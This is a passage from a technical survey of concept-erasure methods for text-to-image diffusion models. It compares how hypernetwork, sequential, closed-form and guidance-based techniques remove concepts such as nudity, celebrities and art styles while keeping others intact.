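| MACE | 6.3 | 9.2 | 158 | 78.5 | 50.6 |
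| Concept hierarchy | 7.5 | 4.2 | 121 | 83.4 | 65.0 |

Before erasure, the classifiers recognised about 87% of the celebrities and 97% of the objects. The concept hierarchy had the best overall balance, but it still lost about a third of the objects it was supposed to keep. Recognition of kept objects fell as more concepts were erased, from 87.0% with ten objects and ten celebrities erased to 73.9% with 20 of each.

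Results for the other methods vary widely between papers. SPM left 639 body parts here, not far below the 743 that Wójcik and colleagues counted for the unedited model at the same detector threshold. Yet Lyu and colleagues report an 85.3% reduction when they erased nudity alone. MACE left objects recognisable in 9.2% of images here, but the figure was 73% in a comparison that Wójcik and colleagues reprint, where the targets were ten everyday object classes. These gaps suggest that the settings matter at least as much as the method.

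Erasing a new concept still requires training, along with prompts, pictures and masks showing where the concept appears. If the concept joins an existing group, the developer presumably has to retrain that group's adapter. Tu and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for concepts that share no obvious category. A newly identified harm could easily be such a concept.

### A network that generates adapters

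A hypernetwork is a network that outputs weights for another network. In principle, a hypernetwork could learn to erase concepts in general and then produce an adapter for a new concept immediately. UnHype (Wójcik et al.) feeds the prompt's CLIP embedding into a hypernetwork, which returns a LoRA adapter for that prompt. The adapter should suppress a listed target if the prompt mentions one, and otherwise be close to zero.

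The obvious way to train a hypernetwork is to show it many finished adapters, but someone would first have to train an adapter for every concept. UnHype avoids this by predicting the adapter at every step of an imaginary training run. Let $H(c, s)$ be the predicted adapter for concept $c$ after $s$ steps. The hypernetwork learns to minimise

$$\lVert H(c, s+1) - H(c, s) + \eta\nabla L\rVert^2$$

where $L$ is an erasure loss similar to ESD's and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The error is zero when the change from one predicted adapter to the next equals the update that ordinary training would make. For concepts to keep, a second loss holds the output at its starting value of zero. When someone uses the model, the hypernetwork goes straight to the last step, which adds about 6% to the generation time.

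On the 100-celebrity test, a single UnHype model left 0.5% of erased celebrities recognisable and kept 86.4% of the others, better than MACE on both counts. On I2P prompts, it cut exposed body parts from 743 to 8 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 605 to 32 on FLUX. In the test with groups of similar classes, recognition fell to 9.0% for the erased classes and was 83.3% for the others. Some individual classes still did badly, such as Chesapeake Bay retrievers, whose recognition fell from 93.3% to 16.0% after the model erased golden and Labrador retrievers.

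The tests by Wójcik and colleagues don't establish that their hypernetwork can produce adapters for "any arbitrary text concept", as they write. The celebrity test covered only the 100 celebrities to erase, all of whom were in the training list, and the 100 to keep. The closest they came to testing a new concept was prompting with synonyms of an erased one. After they erased "bird", CLIP recognised birds in 11.9% of images from prompts with synonyms, down from 95.5%. For ships, the figure fell from 64.2% to 2.5%. The paper describes the synonyms as unseen, but the test words for aeroplanes ("aircraft", "plane" and "jet") all appear in its own list of training terms.

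Even real success with synonyms would show only that the hypernetwork recognises different names for a listed target. It can also react to the wrong meaning of a word. Erasing nudity changed the pictures produced by prompts such as "a nude color lipstick" and "a naked mole rat".

In HyperErase, Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) train a hypernetwork on finished adapters. They ran ESD on each of 14 concepts (nudity, three artists and ten objects) and saved 50 versions of the adapter from each run. The hypernetwork learned to reproduce these adapters from prompts, generating a grid of about 9.8 million numbers each time, including padding.

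HyperErase closely reproduced ESD's results. Classifiers recognised erased objects in 3.9% of images, compared with 3.6% when ESD erased each object separately. They recognised objects meant to be kept in 62.8% of images, compared with 62.5% for ESD. HyperErase also inherited ESD's weaknesses. A detector found 621 exposed body parts in the original model's images, 357 after ESD and 359 after HyperErase, so both methods removed less than half. Training HyperErase on 14 concepts instead of three made little difference, raising the count from 348 to 359.

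HyperErase was trained on all 14 target concepts, so its results don't show whether it can erase a new one. It is also meant to return an adapter close to zero for any prompt outside its list, which would leave unlisted concepts in place. UnHype has the same aim for unrelated concepts. Both receive only the user's prompt, which doesn't indicate whether a developer has banned something new, so the developer has to change the hypernetwork itself to add a target.

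Sun and colleagues tried adding concepts by training the hypernetwork on them one after another, without showing it the earlier ones again. When nudity came first, the final model produced 666 exposed body parts, more than the original model did. The average recognition rate for an erased object was 69.2% when it came first, compared with 4.0% when it came last. To add a concept safely, a developer would probably have to run ESD on it and then retrain the hypernetwork on the whole list.

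## What happens when concepts are erased one after another?

When a developer fine-tunes the same model again for each new request to erase a concept, the erased concepts mostly stay absent, but the model loses the ability to draw much else. With ordinary fine-tuning methods, the damage becomes severe within about five to twelve requests, though several remedies slow it down. After 100 requests, a model edited with one closed-form method could still draw most of the celebrities it was meant to keep, but the method erased less thoroughly on a different version of Stable Diffusion.

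### Twelve requests in a row

Lee and colleagues began with a version of Stable Diffusion that draws 60 painting styles and 20 objects so reliably that a classifier recognises more than 98% of them. They erased 12 randomly chosen styles one at a time, each time starting from the model left by the previous erasure. In a separate test, they did the same with 12 objects. After each erasure, they checked 12 styles and eight objects that they never erased.

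Concept Ablation and the method of *Sculpting Memory* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which is designed for erasing several concepts, both worked well on the first request. As requests accumulated, a classifier still did not find the erased concepts in the generated images, but it recognised fewer and fewer of the other concepts. In sample images, the model produced nothing meaningful after the twelfth request. Sculpting Memory started out much stronger, but it too had collapsed by then. The high unlearning accuracy at the end of these sequences is therefore partly a result of this collapse.

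Joint erasure, which starts again from the original weights and removes all the concepts together, preserved far more, so the number of erased concepts cannot explain the collapse. Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern in two smaller tests. Concept Ablation broke down after erasing only six celebrities, and ESD broke down on celebrities in SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion.

### Parameter drift

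To find the cause, Lee and colleagues measured parameter drift, the distance $\lVert\theta_n - \theta_0\rVert$ between the weights after request $n$ and the original weights. After one request, drift was similar for sequential and joint erasure. It then grew quickly under sequential erasure but stayed almost constant under joint erasure, even though each joint run removed more concepts than the last. Erasing each concept separately from the original model produced about the same small drift.

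They connect drift to lost ability with a standard approximation. Let $L$ be the ordinary training loss on the concepts that the model should keep. Near the original weights, a second-order expansion gives

$$\lvert L(\theta_n) - L(\theta_0)\rvert \le \lVert\nabla L\rVert\,\lVert\theta_n - \theta_0\rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert H\rVert\,\lVert\theta_n - \theta_0\rVert^2$$

where $\nabla L$ is the slope of the loss at the original weights and $H$ its curvature. Training has already made the slope small, so the second term matters more as drift grows. Doubling the drift then quadruples the possible damage.

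The bound shows that a model with little drift is safe, but not that a model with a lot of drift must be damaged. It also leaves out higher-order terms, which become important at large distances, where the collapse happens. Lee and colleagues estimated the curvature by moving the weights in random directions. The loss surface was nearly flat close to the original weights and more strongly curved further away, which fits a model that survives one erasure but not twelve. However, an erasure does not move the weights in a random direction, and may well move them in a steeper one.

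Extra training steps do not explain why a model drifts further when concepts are erased one after another than when they are erased jointly. Lee and colleagues tested this by stopping sequential and joint runs once they reached 99% unlearning accuracy. After six concepts, both had taken 2,100 steps from the original weights, but the sequentially edited model had drifted much further. They leave open what keeps drift low in a joint run.

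### When edits add up

The size of each edit is only part of the problem, because edits can also reinforce one another. Suppose 100 edits each change the model's response to some unrelated prompt by a vector $e_i$ of length 1. The squared size of the total change is

$$\Big\lVert\sum_i e_i\Big\rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert e_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{i\ne j} e_i\cdot e_j$$

The first sum has 100 terms and the second has 9,900. If all the edits are orthogonal (at right angles), the second sum is zero and the total is 100. If they all point the same way, the total is 10,000. Even a dot product of 0.1 between every pair raises the total to 1,090, more than ten times the orthogonal case.

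*Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, the October 2026 paper that introduces CEASE, applies this reasoning to closed-form edits. Its starting point is that an edit for a single target can be written as $\Delta_i = \alpha_i\beta_i^\top$. For a prompt vector $c$, the combined effect of all edits on the value vector is then

$$\sum_i (\beta_i^\top c)\,\alpha_i$$

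The number $\beta_i^\top c$ measures how strongly the prompt triggers edit $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the direction in which that edit pushes the output. Damage builds up when one prompt triggers many edits that push the output in similar directions.

A shared anchor makes the first condition likely. If every erased celebrity becomes "person", then each edit can also change the response to "person" itself. The paper splits a prompt vector into a part along the anchor $c_*$ and a remainder:

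$$c = s\,c_* + c_\perp, \qquad \beta_i^\top c = s\,\beta_i^\top c_* + \beta_i^\top c_\perp$$

A prompt such as "a woman on a bench" presumably has something in common with "person", so $s$ is not zero and the prompt triggers every edit slightly. The replacement portraits for erased celebrities also get worse, because they depend on the same weights. After 100 edits with SPEED, the closed-form method on which CEASE builds, a prompt for Tom Cruise produced noise instead of an ordinary portrait.

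Lee and colleagues found that fine-tuning runs with the same anchor change the weights in correlated directions. This overlap could help when concepts are erased in a joint run but hurt in a long sequence, where the correlated changes accumulate.

The interference measure does not always match image quality. UCE finished with slightly less interference than CEASE on unrelated prompts and on the erased target, yet its images were far worse. (The published graph shows UCE's curve above CEASE's only because it doubles UCE's values.) This mismatch may be partly because the measure covers only the value matrices, while UCE also edits the keys. The analysis explains the difference between SPEED and CEASE better than it explains differences among unrelated methods.

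### Making each change smaller

Lee and colleagues tried three general ways to limit drift. One adds a penalty for changing the weights:

$$L_{\text{erase}} + \lambda\lVert\theta - \theta_{n-1}\rVert_p^p$$

With $p = 1$, the penalty favours changing few weights, while with $p = 2$ it favours small changes to many. Both penalties measure distance from the previous model, $\theta_{n-1}$, rather than the original, so small changes can add up to a large one over a long series of erasures.

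Another is the selective fine-tuning described earlier, which trains only the few per cent of weights that matter most to the erasure.

The third is model merging, which averages the largest weight changes from each of the separately erased models. No run builds on another, so drift cannot accumulate from one run to the next. However, a plain average of 12 edits to different weights would apply each at a twelfth of its strength, which may be too weak to erase the concept, so the developer has to choose the merging coefficients carefully.

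All three reduced drift and improved retention, and merging did best overall. These results are better evidence that drift contributes to the collapse than the bound is. However, all three protected unrelated concepts better than similar ones. For instance, after styles were erased, the model retained objects better than other styles.

### Protecting the target's neighbours

Erasing a concept damages similar concepts more than others, partly because the key and value matrices are linear, and a linear layer maps nearby word vectors to nearby outputs. When Lee and colleagues erased the style "Abstractionism", recognition fell most for the styles with the most similar text embeddings. The keys and values of similar concepts also changed more.

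Their remedy is gradient projection. It protects a set of similar concepts, which a language model helps to choose. If the columns of a matrix $C$ hold their text embeddings, then

$$P = C(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top, \qquad g' = (I - P)\,g$$

where $g$ is the gradient that would erase the target and $g'$ is the part used for training. The projection removes every component that lies along the protected embeddings. If the gradient is $(3, 4)$ and the only neighbour lies along $(1, 0)$, training uses $(0, 4)$. The idea is the same as SPEED's null space, but it applies to each training step and chooses new concepts to protect for each target.

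Gradient projection retained similar concepts best in both 12-request tests. When the targets were objects, it did slightly worse on unrelated concepts than selective fine-tuning or merging, and on SDXL, merging beat it outright. Combining it with another remedy helped further. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with selective fine-tuning plus gradient projection.

Any method that protects a list of concepts can still damage concepts that aren't on it. In *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used SalUn to erase a single concept, Van Gogh's style, while protecting 20 objects. In their sample pictures, other styles such as "Ink Art" got worse, and so did an ordinary kitchen scene. They warn that such damage is hard to diagnose and can accumulate.

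Cheng and colleagues therefore do without a retain set. They train the new model so that the original model finds as little as possible of the concept $y$ in its pictures $x$, which they measure as

$$I(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\int \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_0(x_\alpha) - \epsilon_0(x_\alpha \mid y)\rVert^2\right]d\alpha$$

Here $x_\alpha$ is the picture with noise added at level $\alpha$, and $\epsilon_0$ is the original model's noise prediction. If adding the concept's name hardly changes the prediction at any noise level, the picture probably contains little of the concept. To limit other damage, training also keeps the new model's pictures close to what the original generates without a prompt.

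### Copying an earlier model

Several methods use distillation, which trains one network to reproduce another's predictions. Here, the network being edited learns to reproduce an earlier version's predictions on harmless prompts. The methods differ in which version they copy and which prompts they use.

Han and colleagues noticed that as ESD erased more concepts, the model's images matched their prompts less well. After ESD erased Van Gogh, a prompt for a painting of sunflowers still produced sunflowers. After it also erased Picasso, the prompt produced mostly portraits and a few sunflowers. Their method erases concepts with an ESD-style loss and adds a distillation loss that trains the edited model to match the original on the prompts where their outputs differ most.

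Han and colleagues erased Van Gogh, Picasso, Monet and Cézanne in that order. By the end, their method's CLIP score was 5.0 points above ESD's. Human judges ranked pictures from the original model, ESD and the new method by how well they matched their prompts, with 1 as the best rank. The new method averaged 1.78 and ESD 2.96. The judges thought ESD removed the last two styles slightly more thoroughly, but Han and colleagues attribute this to the general damage ESD had done.

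In Sculpting Memory, Li and colleagues replace each target with its broader category, such as "fish" for a tench, and train the model to match the previous model's response to that category. This is closer to protecting an anchor than to protecting the old erasures directly. They also restrict training to a set of important weights, which they update during training. After they erased ten object classes, a classifier still recognised the targets in 8.4% of images, compared with 17.5% when the set of weights stayed fixed.

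That test left no classes to retain, so it provides little evidence about preservation. In another test, which erased only three of the ten classes, a classifier recognised the other seven in 90.0% of images.

The original model is an undamaged teacher, but it can still draw every erased concept, so the developer must keep those concepts out of the distillation prompts. The previous model already reflects the earlier erasures, but using it as the teacher trains the next model to reproduce any damage those erasures caused.

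George, Murata and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, first titled *Distill, Forget, Repeat*, also copy the previous model. They choose the prompts by asking how similarly the model itself treats them. For two prompts $p_a$ and $p_b$, they give the model the same $K$ noisy images and compare its predictions:

$$d(p_a, p_b) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert\epsilon(z_k, t_k, p_a) - \epsilon(z_k, t_k, p_b)\rVert^2$$

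When the distance between two prompts is small, redirecting one to the other requires only a small change. For each of 100 prompts that mention the target, a language model suggests ten replacements, and the method picks the nearest. A sliced apple on a wooden board becomes "a sliced red fruit", while an Apple logo on a laptop becomes the logo of an unnamed technology company. The method uses the same measure to select ten neighbouring concepts, and trains the diffusion model to keep its previous response to them. The loss also penalises changes to the weights.

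Choosing replacements again for each request also avoids relying on fixed anchors, which may themselves have to be erased later. For example, a developer who replaced "apple" with "orange" may later have to erase "orange".

### Ten mixed requests

George and colleagues compared their method with 12 others at erasing ten concepts one after another. The concepts were a mix of objects, styles, characters and real people, including golf balls, Van Gogh's style, Pikachu and Lionel Messi. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate the images and a vision-language model to judge them, and averaged the results over five random orders. The table shows seven of the methods. Each cell gives the percentage after the first erasure request, then after the tenth.

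| Method | Erased concept absent | Related concept recognised | Unrelated concept recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 99 → 96 | 55 → 9 | 77 → 8 |
| MACE | 99 → 97 | 69 → 3 | 83 → 2 |
| Adaptive Guided Erasure | 99 → 99 | 49 → 15 | 82 → 23 |
| Concept Ablation | 95 → 90 | 73 → 34 | 84 → 34 |
| Sculpting Memory | 96 → 73 | 70 → 58 | 84 → 67 |
| Gradient projection | 99 → 83 | 68 → 61 | 85 → 71 |
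| George and colleagues | 99 → 90 | 84 → 72 | 89 → 87 |

MACE is designed to erase 100 concepts at once, and in the joint test that Wójcik and colleagues report, it kept 81.8% of the other celebrities recognisable. When it erased concepts one after another, it had lost almost everything by the fifth request. A method that erases many concepts well at once may therefore fail quickly when a developer applies it repeatedly.

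Adaptive Guided Erasure chooses a suitable anchor for each target but still collapsed, so a good anchor is not enough. The results of George and colleagues' own ablation test agree. Without the training on neighbouring concepts, their method kept only 39% of related concepts after ten requests. Without the weight penalty, it kept 61%, and with both it kept 74%. (The main comparison gives 72%.)

George and colleagues' method had the best balance in the table, but they also ran the comparison. Each removal request took about an hour on three H100 processors, and they note that a deployed model might need hundreds or thousands of removals. They also found styles harder to erase than objects and people, because many pictures share the features of a style.

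### CEASE's two constraints

CEASE takes SPEED's closed-form edit and adds two restrictions, one for each source of interference. The first is that no edit may change the response to the shared anchor:

$$\Delta_i c_* = 0$$

SPEED has a short list of vectors that an edit must leave exactly unchanged, and CEASE adds the anchor to that list. This prevents the shift in the anchor's output seen in the worked example for UCE. It also removes the anchor's contribution to every other prompt, no matter how many edits follow.

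The second restriction keeps a new edit away from the directions in which earlier edits have already pushed the output. CEASE adds up all the past edits and finds the main output directions of the sum, $U$, by singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into its strongest components. It then applies only the part of the new edit at right angles to them:

$$\Delta_i' = (I - UU^\top)\,\Delta_i$$

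It does this only when past edits noticeably affect the new target. Because it works from their sum, it does not have to store each edit separately.

Suppose earlier edits have moved some output by $(1, 0)$, and a new edit would move it by $(0.6, 0.8)$. Together they would move it by $(1.6, 0.8)$, which has a squared length of 3.2. CEASE reduces the new edit to $(0, 0.8)$, so the total becomes $(1, 0.8)$, with a squared length of 1.64. This also weakens the new edit, whose length falls from 1 to 0.8, so reducing interference can make erasure less complete.

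Adding only the anchor restriction to SPEED gives most of the benefit of adding both restrictions. After 100 celebrity erasures on Stable Diffusion 1.4, SPEED alone kept 54.4% of the other celebrities recognisable. This rose to 65.2% with only the anchor restriction, 63.7% with only the second restriction, and 65.9% with both. A developer who wanted a simpler method could probably use just the anchor restriction.

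### One hundred celebrities

The CEASE comparison is much longer than the others, erasing 100 celebrities one at a time and checking 100 others who should remain. A vision-language model tries to name the person in each picture. The FID here compares the edited model's images for 1,000 everyday COCO captions with the unedited model's images.

| Method | Erased celebrities recognised (%) | Kept celebrities recognised (%) | CLIP score, everyday prompts | FID, everyday prompts |
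|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 88.0 | 70.6 | 26.5 | 0 |
| ESD | 23.0 | 12.9 | 22.0 | 61.5 |
| UCE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 | 241.4 |
| RECE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.3 | 616.5 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.3 | 50.7 |
| Gradient projection | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.2 | 303.9 |
| Sculpting Memory | 1.0 | 0.3 | 25.3 | 47.5 |
| SPEED | 0.3 | 54.4 | 22.1 | 107.2 |
| CEASE | 3.5 | 65.9 | 26.2 | 46.2 |

UCE, RECE and gradient projection scored 0% on both the erased celebrities and the kept ones because they had stopped producing usable pictures of anything. Their score on the erased celebrities is therefore little evidence of successful erasure. RECE also became numerically unstable. In a rerun with three rounds of its search per request, it crashed at request 61 because it had to invert a matrix that had no inverse.

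Concept Ablation and Sculpting Memory failed in a different way. Models edited with either method still generated everyday scenes fairly well, but hardly any recognisable celebrities, whether erased or not, as if the whole category had been erased. Testing with only general prompts would not have revealed this, since Sculpting Memory's CLIP score and FID were close to CEASE's.

CEASE did much better than the other methods on celebrities, and five random orders of the same requests gave nearly identical results. Its lead is less clear elsewhere. With 100 artists' styles, the paper reports an FID 73% lower than that of the strongest earlier method, but that comparison is with SPEED (50.3 against 188.8). Sculpting Memory had a lower FID than CEASE in the same test, at 42.5, though it did much more damage to the styles it was supposed to keep. With 100 objects and characters, CEASE kept 71.0%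 of those not being erased recognisable, compared with 66.2% for SPEED, but it also left 11.8% of the erased ones recognisable, compared with 5.7% for SPEED.

ESD did severe damage on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but barely worked on the closely related version 1.5, where it left 79.2% of the erased celebrities and kept 58.2% of the others. Results from a single sequence of erasures are weak evidence of how ESD would behave with settings tuned for the model.

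The comparison leaves out the practical alternative of erasing the whole list again from the original weights at every request. Even UCE kept 33.3% of the other celebrities in Wójcik and colleagues' joint test, although they used a different detector. Closed-form methods can redo a long list in seconds, so CEASE is most useful to someone who has only an edited model.

### Why gradient projection did so badly here

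Gradient projection gave good results over 12 requests in Lee and colleagues' tests, and George and colleagues also found that it preserved most concepts over ten. Over 100 requests, however, Lee and colleagues found that it kept none of the celebrities.

One obvious difference is the length of the sequence. Each request protects only the neighbours of its own target, so a celebrity protected during request 3 may be unprotected during request 50. Slight damage from each unprotected edit could add up to a total loss.

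The training settings differ too. The CEASE researchers trained gradient projection for 2,000 steps per celebrity, or 200,000 in total, while Lee and colleagues' runs that stopped early needed an average of 350 per concept. In the CEASE comparison, plain Concept Ablation got only 100 steps per celebrity and finished with a much better CLIP score on everyday prompts (24.3 against 14.2). Gradient projection only adds a restriction to Concept Ablation, which is meant to protect other concepts and should not make general pictures so much worse. The training settings probably account for much of this gap, although the two runs differed in learning rate as well as number of steps.

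The results for styles only partly support this explanation. The researchers used 1,000 steps per style, and the final CLIP score was 23.6 on version 1.4 but 13.7 on version 2.1, about as bad as in the celebrity test. So fewer steps do not reliably prevent the collapse.

The methods also used different information about what to protect. In every edit, SPEED and CEASE protect a fixed retain set that appears to contain the same celebrities later used in the test. Gradient projection relies on a language model to suggest concepts to protect. The result shows that these settings fail over 100 celebrities, but it does not separate the effect of the longer sequence from that of the settings. Separating them would require running Lee and colleagues' settings over all 100.

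### Weaker erasure on Stable Diffusion 2.1

On version 2.1, CEASE left 34.2% of the erased celebrities recognisable. SPEED, the simpler method, left 12.2% and kept slightly more of the other celebrities recognisable, 72.0% against 69.6%. CEASE changed everyday pictures slightly less, with an FID of 38.2 against 41.9.

This is probably because there was less interference to prevent. Version 2.1 has a different text encoder, whose word vectors contain 1,024 numbers instead of 768, so there is more room for edits that don't interfere with one another. SPEED's CLIP score on everyday prompts fell only from 26.3 to 26.1 after 100 requests, compared with a fall from 26.5 to 22.1 on version 1.4. CEASE's restrictions would then weaken each erasure for little benefit.

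Objects and characters show the same trade-off. On version 2.1, a classifier recognised 74.3% of the targeted objects and characters before editing, 47.7% after CEASE and 34.6% after SPEED. A developer would need to test both methods on their particular model. CEASE has no published test on FLUX.

### Do earlier erasures come back?

In Lee and colleagues' tests, the erased concepts stayed absent, but only as the model collapsed. Tests of methods that keep more of the model intact are more informative. In George and colleagues' comparison, the share of images without the erased concepts fell with Sculpting Memory from 96% after one erasure request to 64% after five, and with gradient projection from 99% to 86%. These averages do not show whether old concepts returned or new ones were harder to remove.

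For ESD-u, the share fell from 97% to 83% and then rose to 93% after ten requests. Over the same period, recognition of unrelated concepts dropped from 75% to 15%, so the apparent recovery may have occurred only because the model could no longer draw much of anything.

Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence from a related problem in *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-Based Regularization*. They delete individual training images instead of concepts, so a model that loses one photograph of a dog should still draw dogs. On a model that generates faces, they measured how similar the model's reconstruction was to the first deleted image as they deleted more images. The similarity fell at first, but sometimes rose again as later deletions changed the weights.

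Their remedy records how each deletion changed the model's response to a few noisy versions of the deleted image. Later training incurs a penalty only if it undoes any of that change. If a deletion lowered a response from 5 to 2, a later rise to 3 is penalized, but a further fall to 1 is not. This gives later training more freedom than forcing the response to stay at 2.

The measured benefit is small. After 50 deletions from the face model, the average similarity to the deleted images was 0.397 with this method and 0.411 with the best comparable one, and each figure varied by about 0.07 between runs. FID improved from 31.5 to 25.5 but also varied widely. The same penalty might help preserve concept erasures, but Jeong and colleagues tested it only on individual images.

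### Few sequences contain harmful content

Lee and colleagues erase sequences of styles, objects and celebrities. CEASE's 100-request tests and George and colleagues' ten requests cover the same kinds of concept, plus characters such as Pikachu. None of the three includes violence or sexual content.

Han and colleagues erased two harmful concepts in sequence, "eroticism" and then "violence". A detector found no eroticism in 39% of the original model's images, 95% after the first step and 99% after the second. For violence, the figures were 51%, 69% and 93%. The first erasure also removed some violence, and the second did not undo the first, but two steps are too few to show the collapse that appeared elsewhere after five or more. Li and colleagues cut detections of exposed body parts from 743 to 47, but they erased "naked" and "sexual" together, not in sequence.

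Harmful concepts may well behave differently, partly because nudity can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Harmful concepts also lack a common anchor. Each CEASE sequence uses one anchor ("person", "art" or "object"), but a real series of requests might include a celebrity's face, a type of gore and a sexual act. The developer would then have to protect several anchors at once, and each would further limit how the next erasure could change the model.

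## Can a new concept be blocked during generation, without changing the weights?

An operator who controls the software that runs the model can block a new concept without changing the weights. Several methods steer each image away from unwanted content during generation or repair it afterwards. To block a new concept, the operator adds words to a list or examples to a folder. Most of these methods make every image take about 1.5 to 5 times as long to generate.

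### Safe Latent Diffusion

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which Schramowski and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a safety term to classifier-free guidance. At each step, the network makes a third prediction, for a text $h$ that lists unwanted content:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing) + \alpha\left[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing)\right] - \gamma \odot \left[\epsilon(z_t, h) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing)\right]$$

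SLD subtracts the last bracket, which is what $h$ would add to the picture. The symbol $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication, so each number in the prediction has its own strength $\gamma$. SLD sets $\gamma$ to zero wherever the prompt's prediction exceeds the prediction for $h$ by at least a threshold. Elsewhere, $\gamma$ grows with the gap between the two, up to a limit. SLD also skips this subtraction during a warm-up period at the start.

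In the earlier one-number example, the prediction is 0.2 for an empty prompt and 0.5 for the concept's name. Suppose a prompt hints at the concept without naming it and gives 0.4. Ordinary guidance with a scale of 7.5 produces $0.2 + 7.5 \times 0.2 = 1.7$. With $\gamma = 5$, the safety term subtracts $5 \times 0.3 = 1.5$, which leaves 0.2, the same as the prediction for an empty prompt.

Blocking a concept without changing the weights can still alter unrelated images. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* compares SLD with fine-tuned models on 151 adversarial prompts for nudity. The unguarded model produced clearly explicit images for 74.2% of them, SLD's strongest preset for 25.8%, and a model fine-tuned by safe self-distillation for 24.5%. But FID between everyday images from the guarded and unguarded models was 18.5 for SLD and 4.7 for safe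 self-distillation. Software differences may explain part of this gap, because SLD's weakest preset still had an FID of 11.1 even though it removed no nudity on these prompts.

### SAFREE

SAFREE, a 2025 method by Yoon and colleagues, changes the prompt's word vectors instead of the noise predictions. The operator lists unsafe phrases, whose embeddings span an unsafe subspace. SAFREE looks for words in the prompt that lie too close to this subspace and removes the part of each such vector $e$ that lies inside it. In outline, this is gradient projection applied to word vectors, with $P$ now projecting onto the unsafe subspace:

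$$e' = (I - P)\,e$$

If the unsafe subspace is the line along $(1, 0)$, a word at $(0.6, 0.8)$ moves to $(0, 0.8)$. *InGuard* (2026), a paper on a safety system from Alibaba, describes SAFREE's trigger as a hard threshold, so a word at $(0.1, 1)$ would probably stay unchanged. A second component of SAFREE adjusts the altered prompt's influence as denoising proceeds.

SAFREE works best when the prompt contains recognisably unsafe words. In the tests of example-based guidance, it raised the share of acceptable images from 15.0% to 81.7% for "shocking" content, but only from 25.0% to 28.3% for harassment, which a prompt can imply without using any listed word.

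SLD and SAFREE both use fixed rules to decide when to act. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) adds a controller that makes this decision at every step. It estimates how much the correction would also work against the harmless parts of the prompt, then adds a strong correction, a milder one, or none on top of the original safeguard. On Ring-A-Bell, a set of adversarial nudity prompts, the controller cut the attack success rate from 48.1% to 8.9% with SLD and from 27.8% to 2.5% with SAFREE. Image quality, as measured by FID, also improved in both cases.

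### Guidance from a folder of examples

A single term such as "violence" merges blood, weapons and fighting into one direction, which may fit none of them well. Example-based spatial guidance (EBSG) divides each harm into about four groups. Each group pairs phrases to avoid with safe replacements, such as "knife attack" with "handshake", and can include example pictures.

During generation, EBSG first checks whether the prompt is pulling the picture towards the harm. It compares what the prompt adds to the prediction with what the harm's name adds:

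$$\cos\left(\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing),\; \epsilon(z_t, h) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing)\right) > \tau$$

Once this similarity exceeds the threshold $\tau$, guidance stays on for the remaining steps. EBSG then uses attention maps to find where each group appears in the picture, and assigns every location to the group that matches it best. Finally, it pushes each location from the harmful phrases towards their replacements:

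$$\tilde\epsilon_{\text{safe}} = \tilde\epsilon + s\sum_f M_f \odot \left[\epsilon(z_t, a_f) - \epsilon(z_t, h_f)\right]$$

Here $h_f$ and $a_f$ are the average embeddings of the harmful and safe phrases in group $f$, $M_f$ is the map of where the group appears, and $s$ is the strength.

The tests of EBSG used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 60 prompts for each of seven harms: sexual content, violence, self-harm, shocking content, illegal activity, harassment and hate. A vision-language model sorted the images into four classes: safe, partly safe, harmful and off topic. The table combines "safe" and "partly safe" as acceptable. An off-topic image contains nothing relevant to the harm's category, for example no person when the category is nudity. The first two columns of results give percentages averaged over the seven harms, in the order acceptable / harmful / off topic.

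| Method | Blocking one harm at a time | Blocking all seven together | Seconds per image, one harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 35.0 / 63.1 / 1.9 | – | 2.6 |
| SLD, strongest preset | 39.5 / 22.4 / 38.1 | 44.3 / 21.9 / 33.8 | 8.9 |
| SAFREE | 54.5 / 41.9 / 3.6 | 41.9 / 28.1 / 30.0 | 8.7 |
| EBSG | 73.6 / 12.1 / 14.3 | 73.1 / 7.9 / 19.1 | 14.0 |

EBSG handled a longer list of harms much better than SAFREE. When SAFREE blocked all seven harms at once, harmful images became rarer, but nearly a third of the images no longer showed their subject.

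The ranking depends partly on what counts as success. For self-harm, SLD's strongest preset left only 8.3% of images clearly harmful, compared with 28.3% for EBSG, but it did so by making 86.7% of the images off topic. Most of EBSG's acceptable self-harm images were only partly safe. The automated judge agreed with human raters in 93.0% of cases for sexual content but only 70.0% for harassment.

Covering a new harm takes little writing. When a language model wrote the phrase packs, with one harmful and one safe phrase per group and no human editing, 69.8% of the images were acceptable. Tuning takes more care, since the main results use separate settings for each harm and, according to the paper, new concepts need some calibration.

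Using 10 denoising steps instead of 50 cuts EBSG's time to 2.8 seconds per image, with 60.2% of images acceptable. At that speed, however, it has no advantage over TRCE, the best weight edit in the comparison, which reached 64.8% with no added time per image.

### Steering a flow-matching model

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Vector Erasure*, apply a similar idea to FLUX.1 dev, where the network predicts a velocity. They subtract the velocity for the target $c$ from the velocity for an anchor $a$, which gives a direction that leads away from the target:

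$$\Delta v = v(z_t, a) - v(z_t, c)$$

They then measure how far the velocity for the user's prompt, $v_{\text{user}}$, points along this direction:

$$p = \frac{v_{\text{user}} \cdot \Delta v}{\lVert\Delta v\rVert}$$

A strongly negative $p$ means that the picture is heading towards the target. When $p$ falls below a threshold $\tau$, the method adds a correction:

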